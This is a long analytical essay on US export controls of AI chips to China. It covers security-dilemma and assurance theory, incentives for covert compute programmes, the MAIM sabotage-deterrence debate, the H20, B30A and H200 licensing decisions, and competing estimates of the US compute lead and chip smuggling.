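The political scientist John Herz named the underlying problem the "security dilemma" in 1950. A state arms to protect itself, but its neighbour can't be sure that is the only purpose and arms in reply. Both end up less secure, though neither wanted a conflict. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage over defenders and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

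AI chips arguably meet both conditions. The same H100 can help train a model that reads medical scans or one that plans missile strikes. And if an early advantage in AI compounds, whoever moves first gains the most.

BIS justified the controls mainly as a response to Chinese weapons and surveillance, but Beijing had reasons to see a broader purpose. In *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), American analysts wrote that Sullivan had in effect erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips. Sullivan had promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight limits on a few technologies. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that the yard became very wide once officials had also described biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security. He adds that nobody in the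 industry thought of 16/14-nanometre chips as cutting edge in 2022, when leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometre chips. A Chinese official who saw Washington restrict such old technology might well doubt that it cared only about the military frontier.

Strictly speaking, a security dilemma requires two states that both want only safety. If Sullivan's aim was to wear an adversary down, Beijing has understood the policy correctly, and reassurance won't help unless the policy changes. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, another essay by Triolo, published in the Cairo Review, quotes a late-2024 essay by Amodei that describes a strategy of "isolating our worst adversaries" until they are better off taking the bargain everyone else has taken. Amodei runs a company and doesn't speak for the American government, but his essay describes the terms a lead might later secure about as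 clearly as anything published.

### What Chinese officials say the controls are for

Since 2022, Chinese officials have described the controls as an attempt to hold China back. The day after BIS issued the first rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to block Chinese companies and preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping told political advisers that Western countries, led by the United States, were containing, encircling and suppressing China. His foreign minister, Qin Gang, said the next day that what Washington called competition was a zero-sum struggle. When Xi met Biden in California that November, he said, according to the Chinese account, that the suppression of China's technology was meant to deprive the Chinese people of their right to development. In an April 2024 call he warned Biden that China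 would not sit back and watch.

These statements are decent evidence of how Beijing wants others to see the controls, but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately believe. China is challenging the controls at the World Trade Organization, so it has an interest in calling them unjust. Its officials also have not said that China would break an agreement on AI, or that American promises are worthless. They keep asking Washington to lift the controls, which makes sense only if they think some American commitments would be worth having.

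### Whether the weaker side can expect fair terms

Political scientists call a promise to leave a state alone if it complies an "assurance". A strong state can easily make credible threats, but its assurances are less believable because little stops it from breaking them. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, a working paper by the Yale political scientist Alexandre Debs (2024), gives two examples. In the 1990s and early 2000s Washington struggled to get Saddam Hussein to cooperate fully with weapons inspectors, because he doubted that cooperation would protect him from attack. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 rebels backed by NATO overthrew and killed him. When an American official proposed the "Libya model" to North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had reason to be wary.

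So there is some historical basis for expecting unfair terms later. But Debs doubts that unreliable assurances are enough to cause a war. In his model, two countries divide something valuable in each of two periods. One makes an offer, and the other accepts or fights. The proposer cannot commit to the same terms for the second period, and the receiver knows that accepting a poor offer would reveal weakness and invite a worse one. Debs finds that the receiver simply asks for more at the start.

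If this carries over to AI, China would ask for more in return for signing instead of refusing to sign. For instance, it might want the controls lifted before it accepted any inspections. That is a guess, since Debs studies wars and his model contains no treaty to cheat on. The worry about revealing weakness does seem to carry over. If China declared all its chips to inspectors, Washington would learn exactly how far behind China was and could then demand more. Even a government that wasn't cheating might therefore prefer to keep some uncertainty.

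Debs still thinks an imbalance of power is dangerous, but for a different reason. The stronger side hopes for a decisive victory, after which it would never have to make concessions again. An American government that expected to win the AI race within a few years might likewise see little point in offering lasting terms.

Other models give more reason to worry about unreliable assurances. Debs reads one by James Fearon and Xiaoyan Jin as implying that unreliable promises lead to war when the sides are unsure of each other's capabilities, but not when they are unsure only of each other's resolve. A hidden stock of chips creates uncertainty about capabilities.

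### When a hidden programme pays

Debs had earlier studied secret arming with Nuno Monteiro in *Known Unknowns* (2014). The paper points out that most large and rapid shifts in the balance of power come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. Many theorists had thought that fast economic growth could shift the balance so much that a declining rival would attack first. If a military investment is visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If a government can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon exists. The paper applies the theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which American inspectors found no active programme to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

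A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the incentives fit together. Suppose a hidden programme costs *c* and brings a gain of *G* if nobody finds it. The other side finds it with probability *p* and then imposes a loss of *L*. The programme pays when (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. To deter it, inspectors need a chance of detection of at least

*p* = (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *L*)

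| Gain from success (*G*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Detection needed to deter (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 percent |
| 30 | 10 | 73 percent |
| 10 | 2 | 75 percent |
| 30 | 2 | 91 percent |

Critics argue that a growing gap raises *G*, China's gain from cheating, so inspectors must catch cheating more often to deter it. But a growing gap also raises *p*, the chance of catching it, because a rival with less compute has to hide more of it to make the same progress. Nobody has measured either effect, and much of the disagreement about the lead is over which is larger.

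The loss *L* may also be too small to deter cheating. China has nuclear weapons, so the United States could hardly invade it over a hidden data centre. Washington could leave the agreement, tighten the controls or attempt sabotage, but Beijing might consider the first two a small addition to what it already suffers. If the United States already restricts everything it can, it has fewer penalties left to threaten.

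The theory also explains why an innocent state might not be safe. If China never cheated, the United States would have no reason to strike on suspicion, and China could then cheat safely. If China always cheated, the United States would always strike, and China would gain nothing by cheating. Neither pattern is stable, so in the model China cheats some of the time and the United States sometimes strikes when China has built nothing. The United States strikes whenever the probability of a hidden programme, multiplied by the damage that programme would do, exceeds what it would lose by striking. If that loss is a fifth of the damage, any suspicion above 20 percent is enough.

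A growing gap probably makes it easier for the leader to strike, so it would do so on weaker suspicion. The weaker state might respond by cheating, since honesty offers little protection, or by inviting inspectors to prove its innocence. Saddam Hussein did neither convincingly. Iran did both at different times. It built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders exposed in 2009, and in 2015 it accepted strict limits and inspections. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits, until the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed them the next year. A critic of the controls could cite Fordow as evidence that a much weaker state will cheat, and the American withdrawal as evidence that it can't rely on a stronger one.

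### A bid for dominance as an invitation to sabotage

In a race to superintelligence, the leader makes the investment that would shift the balance of power, and the weaker state has to decide whether to prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence.

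Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and that no rival could rely on its promise to use them peacefully. In their view, the most likely route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and turn a short lead into an insurmountable one. Rivals could stop this because advanced AI depends on huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, on companies with poor security and on fragile supply chains.

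If they are right, a two-year lead is much less useful than Amodei hoped. A rival that expected to lose everything at the end of those two years might attack the leader's data centres instead of trying to catch up, and inspectors looking for hidden Chinese chips would not prevent that. Triolo also fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

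Hendrycks and his co-authors support the export controls as a way to keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In their account, a bid for dominance is what invites sabotage. A government could in principle hold a large compute lead without making such a bid, but a rival would see the same data centres in either case.

Hendrycks and Khoja report that other researchers doubt several parts of this. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND argue that the threat might not deter anyone, because a state that stops its programme loses as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it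 at months to years. They also say that the danger of attack comes from the race itself, and that agreed warning steps and inspections would reduce it.

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project, so the argument rests on inference and on precedents from nuclear weapons. Those precedents fit poorly, because the United States and Israel sabotaged the nuclear program of Iran, a far weaker country that could not retaliate in kind. China would be attacking a stronger country that has nuclear weapons.

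Fear of sabotage could also encourage secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja want each side to keep its projects visible and vulnerable to the other. But a government that expects an attack has reason to hide and protect its data centres, even if it does not intend to cheat.

### Ending the dependence on foreign chips

Japan is the best historical case for "at any cost". In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off the source of roughly four fifths of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders had reserves for perhaps two years, and they decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and attack Pearl Harbor, although the United States was far stronger. China's position is much less desperate, because chips aren't used up as oil is, and Chinese companies can make worse ones at home while they learn to make better ones.

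Critics say the controls have pushed China to make its own chips. Triolo writes that the controls led China to rapidly replace imports with domestic products, and that American companies lost much of their insight into Chinese chip factories when they had to withdraw their engineers. Daniel Castro's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) argues that the controls helped convince Chinese officials and firms that self-sufficiency was "no longer optional". Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes a similar argument, either because it agrees or because the argument is useful to it. According to the Washington Examiner's *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch* (2026), its chairman said that the controls pushed the company and the Chinese state to invest far more at home.

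The main difficulty with this argument is that China wanted its own chips long before Sullivan's speech. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites an industry estimate that the government has committed well over $150 billion to the sector for 2014 to 2030. Washington may still have supplied some of the motive, because it stopped Intel's sales to Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015, briefly cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019. But the 2014 fund came before all of these actions.

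The controls may have changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the government's goals. The government had encouraged firms to buy domestic chips for eight years, but in 2022 they still bought almost all their AI chips from Nvidia. They then lost access to the best ones, and each new rule made the remaining supply less reliable, which may have made them more willing to buy Chinese chips.

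Defenders of the controls think the critics are wrong. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a reply to Triolo from the same institution that published his essay, calls his diagnosis "exactly backward" and says he overstates the speed and quality of Chinese substitution. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a dual policy in which Beijing subsidises domestic chips and also tries to get the best foreign ones. On that view, looser controls would help both efforts and would not keep China dependent. Martijn Rasser, of the group that hosted Sullivan's speech, told The Cipher Brief that permanent dependence was never realistic, but conceded that a technologically autonomous China "certainly poses a greater risk of strategic surprise".

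In December 2025, Washington decided to allow conditional sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip well above the old limits, but Beijing reportedly discouraged state-linked companies from buying it. Critics of the controls can say that trust was already gone, and defenders can say that Beijing had always meant to replace Nvidia. The episode suggests that the controls may have strengthened China's motive to make its own chips, and that relaxing them doesn't remove it.

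### Motive without means, and cheating without provocation

A government that falls far behind may also stop trying to win. In economists' models of patent races, the trailing firm often drops out once it has no realistic chance of overtaking the leader. Chinese AI companies haven't dropped out, but James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that they concentrate on cheaper, less capable models and that China will probably remain a "fast follower" if the American compute lead lasts. A follower can copy what the leader publishes and has less need of a secret programme. Beijing may be less willing than a firm to drop out, however, because it may think it would lose its security and not just a market.

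If Beijing does want a secret programme, it will probably hide it well. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, in which Barath Harithas imagines the choices of a Chinese planner, suggests that China could pool its chips to give at least one company enough for the largest training runs, and hide the power use of big data centres among aluminium smelters or industrial parks near dams. Harithas thinks the United States might learn of major breakthroughs only one or two years later. He is reasoning from incentives and gives no evidence that China has hidden a data centre in this way. By the earlier formula, a covert project running at a tenth of the leader's speed would gain between one and two and a half months in that time, which a six-month margin could absorb. With equal compute, it would gain between four and eight months.

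China still has too few chips, despite a strong motive to obtain them. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of American AI computing capacity. Harithas himself thinks a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will stop being enough by about 2030, if a single leading model then needs millions of them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest case for the view that restraint prevents cheating. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States was not seeking a lead. Moscow still greatly expanded its own programme, in breach of the 1972 convention. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old laboratories in December 1991. The convention had no inspections that could have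 corrected him sooner. Soviet officials cheated partly out of fear and partly because they had the opportunity.

Sanders expects China to have a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. If the critical period that Amodei described ends by 2030, most of that industry's chips will come too late to affect it. An agreement that had to last through the 2030s, like the one in *AI 2040*, would have to account for all of them.

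## The case for a smaller lead, kept by selling China older chips

If losing foreign chips pushes China to make its own, Washington could keep supplying them. Nvidia has argued for this for years, and parts of the Trump administration took up the idea in 2025. The United States would sell China chips a generation or more behind the best and accept a smaller lead than Sullivan wanted, hoping to keep it longer because Chinese companies would have less reason to pay for a rival industry.

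Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling China older chips. He told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would make the sales, so he has an interest in the policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was blunter on CNBC in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

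### How dependence would work

The idea relies on software as much as hardware. Chinese engineers who can buy Nvidia chips keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's own software, which makes a later switch to Huawei difficult. Huawei loses revenue and customers who would have found faults in its products. Washington can still cut off supply, and that threat grows as China relies more on American chips.

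*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) describes selling China older chips as a return to "relative advantage", its name for the earlier practice of staying a generation or two ahead. Both writers work at the Carnegie Endowment, and Phillips-Robins advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary on chips. They cite reports that the Trump administration plans to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. Unlike the fixed threshold of 2022, an 18-month rule would let the best chip China can buy improve as fast as the frontier does. Trump seems to think in these terms too. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), he suggested in November 2026 that the United States could sell China its Blackwell chips, Nvidia's 2025 generation, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

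The argument works only if Chinese authorities let companies buy the chips, the companies buy them instead of Chinese chips rather than in addition to them, and Chinese leaders tolerate relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off. But Beijing should be less willing to accept this dependence as it gives Washington more leverage.

Selling chips to China need not reduce the time inspectors have to find hidden cheating. In the earlier formula, that time depends on *k*/*d*, the compute lead divided by the hidden share. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival has 10, of which 2 are hidden. The lead is tenfold, the hidden share is a fifth, and *k*/*d* is 50. If the leader sells the rival 10 more units that everyone can count, the lead falls to fivefold, but the hidden share falls to a tenth, and *k*/*d* is still 50. The covert project still has the same two units. If the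 sales also led Chinese companies to buy fewer smuggled chips, inspectors would gain time.

Selling the chips would have other drawbacks for the leader. If inspectors found a rival six months past an agreed ceiling, the leader would then need about 11 months to catch up if its lead were fivefold, compared with nine if it were tenfold (at *a* = 0.5). The rival could also divert some of the purchased chips to a secret project, and a larger declared stock would make it easier to hide that they were missing.

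### The H20 and the B30A

The table compares the Nvidia chips in dispute with the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, and with the B300, then Nvidia's flagship. The figures are approximate.

| Chip | Total processing performance | In H100e | American decision on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 0.15 | restricted April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 0.76 | (Chinese design) |
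| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1.0 | allowed case by case from December 2025 |
| Nvidia B30A | 30,000 | 1.9 | refused late 2025 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 3.8 | not allowed |

The H20 looks several generations old by its processing performance, but it has fast memory, and inference, running a model after training, often depends more on memory than on processing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, estimated in April 2025 that the H20 was 20 percent faster at inference than the banned H100. Developers increasingly use inference to improve their models as well as to serve customers, so a chip that is old by the official measure can still be very useful to frontier developers.

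China already had about a million H20s by then, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered some 1.3 million more, for over $16 billion. The Institute for Progress argued that these shipments would break the 2022 limits on supercomputers. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the exports violated the supercomputer restriction.

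In July the administration reversed itself and let Nvidia apply to sell the H20 again. Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and Chinese officials reportedly found his remarks insulting. In August, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese regulators steered state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects away from the H20, and buyers cancelled many contracts. By October, the Institute for Progress reported, regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and of another reduced Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, though those three customers had wanted $16 billion worth six months earlier.

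Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of this came from Lutnick's remarks, from a plan to protect Huawei, or from a wish to bargain for something better. But Washington had just halted $16 billion of orders with a letter, which gave Chinese officials who wanted to warn companies off American chips a strong example to cite.

The better chip was the B30A. Nvidia planned to build it with one processor die instead of the B300's two, and with half as much high-bandwidth memory, so it would give half the performance for about half the price. On 11 August 2025 Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that the reduction would have meant little, because a customer can connect twice as many chips. It estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20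 percent more than an equally powerful one of B300s, which Chinese subsidies could easily cover.

In November 2025 the White House said it wasn't interested in selling Blackwell chips to China for the time being. A year later, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the administration had never granted Nvidia's request to sell the B30A. The refusal fits a sliding scale, because the B30A was half of a current chip rather than an older one.

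### The H200: licences, orders and deliveries

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. Tom's Hardware reports that officials had come to think selling it, while holding back Blackwell and the newer Rubin generation, could slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead.

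The US government also wanted a 25 percent payment. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where customs officers collect the money as an import duty, and then go on to China. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS wrote the policy into a rule in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports may not reduce manufacturing capacity for American customers, and shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers must have screening procedures, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

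The licensing record became public on 19 November 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters asked to send China 3.4 million chips, mainly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approved chips have more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

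Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals for 75,000 Nvidia chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and for similar numbers of AMD chips to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company Didi got approval for almost 100,000 chips from the two suppliers combined. The records mark these orders as "not shipped".

According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

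Deliveries were a small fraction of this. According to Outlook India, none had arrived by May, and Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. That same month, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found more licensed buyers but still negligible deliveries. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

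Nvidia's accounts imply a similar scale. It sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That was about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. At an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, the sales would amount to 60,000 to 96,000 chips.

The Reuters report also says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. At the same prices, they would be worth $15 billion to $24 billion, so Nvidia can't have recorded most of them as Chinese sales that quarter. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned the chips, or the two people who gave Reuters the figure may have been wrong.

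On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason. Its outlook for the next quarter, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. The day before, Washington had tightened its rules on data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Huang, who had resigned on 12 November, was back as chief executive on 23 November, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. His return may change the policy, but it had not obviously done so by the end of November.

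### What Beijing told the buyers

Chinese ministries have published little about H200 purchases, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people at the companies. Soon after Trump's announcement, the planning commission and the industry ministry reportedly asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for. Regulators considered making companies show that they were also buying Chinese chips. By July 2026, according to a report that CNA cites, officials were telling companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. James reports that when import licences came in August, each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland.

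These reports agree fairly well with one another and with the delivery figures. They describe a government that accepts foreign chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserves the rest of the market for Chinese chipmakers. The dual policy that Perry World House described would look much like that.

### Older than what, and how many?

The Trump administration's scale measures a chip's age against the American frontier, whereas CoCom's measured age against what the rival could build. A chip that counts as old can therefore still be better than anything made in China. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that Nvidia's H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. They expect the gap to grow because Huawei forecasts slower improvement than Nvidia does.

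The number of chips sold matters as well as their age, and many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the cap on sales to China, set at half of American sales, could let China buy as many as two million H200s. That would greatly reduce a US compute lead they estimate at roughly ten to one.

Supporters of sales can point out that a cap exists and that officials can lower it. Phillips-Robins and Tan would keep the sales but change both limits. Under their plan, Washington would allow only chips that match what Chinese factories already make in commercial quantities, and would set volumes to keep the total compute lead around eight or nine to one. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the lead fell below ten to one.

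Either plan would give the policy the number that Sullivan's speech lacked, but someone would have to measure the lead. For 2025, the administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. An error in one year's estimate would also have lasting effects, because the chips sold as a result stay in use for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan conclude that officials have to decide whether they would rather err by selling too many chips or too few.

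Their limit on quality would also weaken the dependence argument. The H200 would exceed that limit today, and a Chinese company has less reason to stay with Nvidia if the chip on offer is no better than Huawei's. Any dependence would then have to come mostly from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

### Whether sales slowed Chinese substitution

The Institute for Progress thinks the dependence argument fails even if Beijing lets the chips in. Controls on equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make, and Huawei can sell all the chips it makes, so American sales don't take customers away from it. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Huawei by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

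A defender of sales could answer that the effect would come later, because engineers who spend the next few years on CUDA will be slower to move when Huawei has chips to spare. There is good evidence that Chinese companies still want American hardware. CNA reports that the price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial market roughly tripled in a year, to more than six million yuan (about $900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that export rules permit, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

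The longest test of whether selling chips to China holds Huawei back came before the H20 ban. Nvidia sold reduced-performance chips there almost continuously from late 2022 to April 2025, in very large numbers, and its customers trained leading models on them. Over roughly the same period, according to the Institute for Progress, Huawei used shell companies to get more than two million processor dies from TSMC and stockpiled a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory. The sales didn't stop Huawei from building up its supply. It might have grown faster without the competition, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

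Since August 2025, sales have been too small to slow Chinese chipmakers. James reports that Chinese chips already dominated the home market when the first H200s arrived. The small sales count against the policy, which needed Beijing's cooperation and didn't get it. They are weaker evidence against the economic reasoning behind it, because Chinese officials would have had less reason to keep imported chips out if they thought the chips wouldn't hurt Huawei.

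## How large the compute lead is and how much of it leaks away

Licensed sales added little to China's compute in 2026, so the American lead depended mostly on what each side's companies bought, built, rented or smuggled. Published figures for the lead range from about 7:1 to 49:1, mainly because analysts count different things. Some leave out smuggled and rented chips.

### Who owns the chips, where they are and who uses them

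One way to measure the compute lead is by who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) combines estimates of chip sales with company accounts, capital spending and analysts' guesses about who bought what. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total, which puts the world's stock above 20 million. On this measure the American lead was about 14 to 1, or a little more if other American owners such as xAI are included. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) also notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they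 use.

Customs records show where chips went rather than who paid for them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on these records, that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. The US lead is therefore about 7 to 1, half the lead measured by ownership. Smuggled servers may explain part of the difference, because Chinese customs officers record some shipments that the exporting country does not. The estimate counts chips in a Malaysian data centre as Malaysian, even if a Chinese company rents all of them.

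The US lead in compute added each year has grown. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter describing the same Epoch data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the compute, because its chips were weaker on average.

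Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, for Epoch AI, that the world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the compute in existence is less than a year old. New sales have grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At either rate, the ratio of US to Chinese compute stocks should approach the ratio of the two countries' additions within a year or two.

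The compute available to Chinese developers includes smuggled and rented chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reported two estimates of the total, made by colleagues who did not share their numbers until both had finished. One added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100e. The other started from demand and got 2.8 million. In that calculation, chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services in China would need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so about 431,000 would have to be installed, and training adds another 128,000. The total of 2.8 million then follows from an assumption that only a fifth of all Chinese AI chips are running at any moment.

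The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends mostly on that last assumption. The writer thought anything from 10 to 30 percent was possible, which gives 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

The Institute for Progress put China at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press account of a South China Morning Post report. The increase from an earlier estimate of 2.7 million, about half a year before, roughly matches the worldwide growth rate, though the two estimates use different methods. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating totals from counts of individual Chinese data centres as lower bounds, since they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

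ServerNews also gives the institute's figure for the American lead, about 16 to 1 in training compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats the ratio for AI computing power generally. That can't be right if China has 4.6 million H100e, because the United States would then need about 74 million, probably more than the whole world had in October. The ratio is more plausible for training compute alone.

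### Chips produced in 2026, and the number format

The largest published estimate of the US compute lead counts only new chips. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) came out the day before Trump announced the H200 decision. It estimated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China.

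The gap between 21 and 49 comes from the number format, which is how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less accurate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate in 4 bits, and the institute counts a B300, the best of them, as three times as powerful in that format as in 8 bits. Hopper chips such as the H200 and Huawei's chips go down only to 8 bits. If developers use 4-bit arithmetic, the estimate of American compute therefore grows while the estimate of Chinese compute barely changes. The lead less than triples, presumably because American companies also own many chips that gain nothing from the format.

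At the time of the estimate, frontier developers mostly calculated in 8 bits, and the institute knew of none that had used Blackwell's 4-bit advantage to train a large model. So 21 was the better guess for training in late 2025, though the right figure may have risen since. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both define an H100e by 8-bit speed, so their totals are comparable with the lower figure.

The institute then estimated that if China could buy H200s without limit, the American advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, though the body of the analysis gives 1.3 as the low end. The high figure assumes modest Chinese purchases and heavy American use of 4-bit arithmetic. The low figure assumes large, subsidised purchases, 8-bit arithmetic, and factories making H200s for China instead of Blackwells for American buyers. Neither scenario occurred in 2026, because the January rule capped exports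 and Beijing let in far fewer chips than the cap allowed.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimated this in two ways, one from the exporting side and one from the Chinese market.

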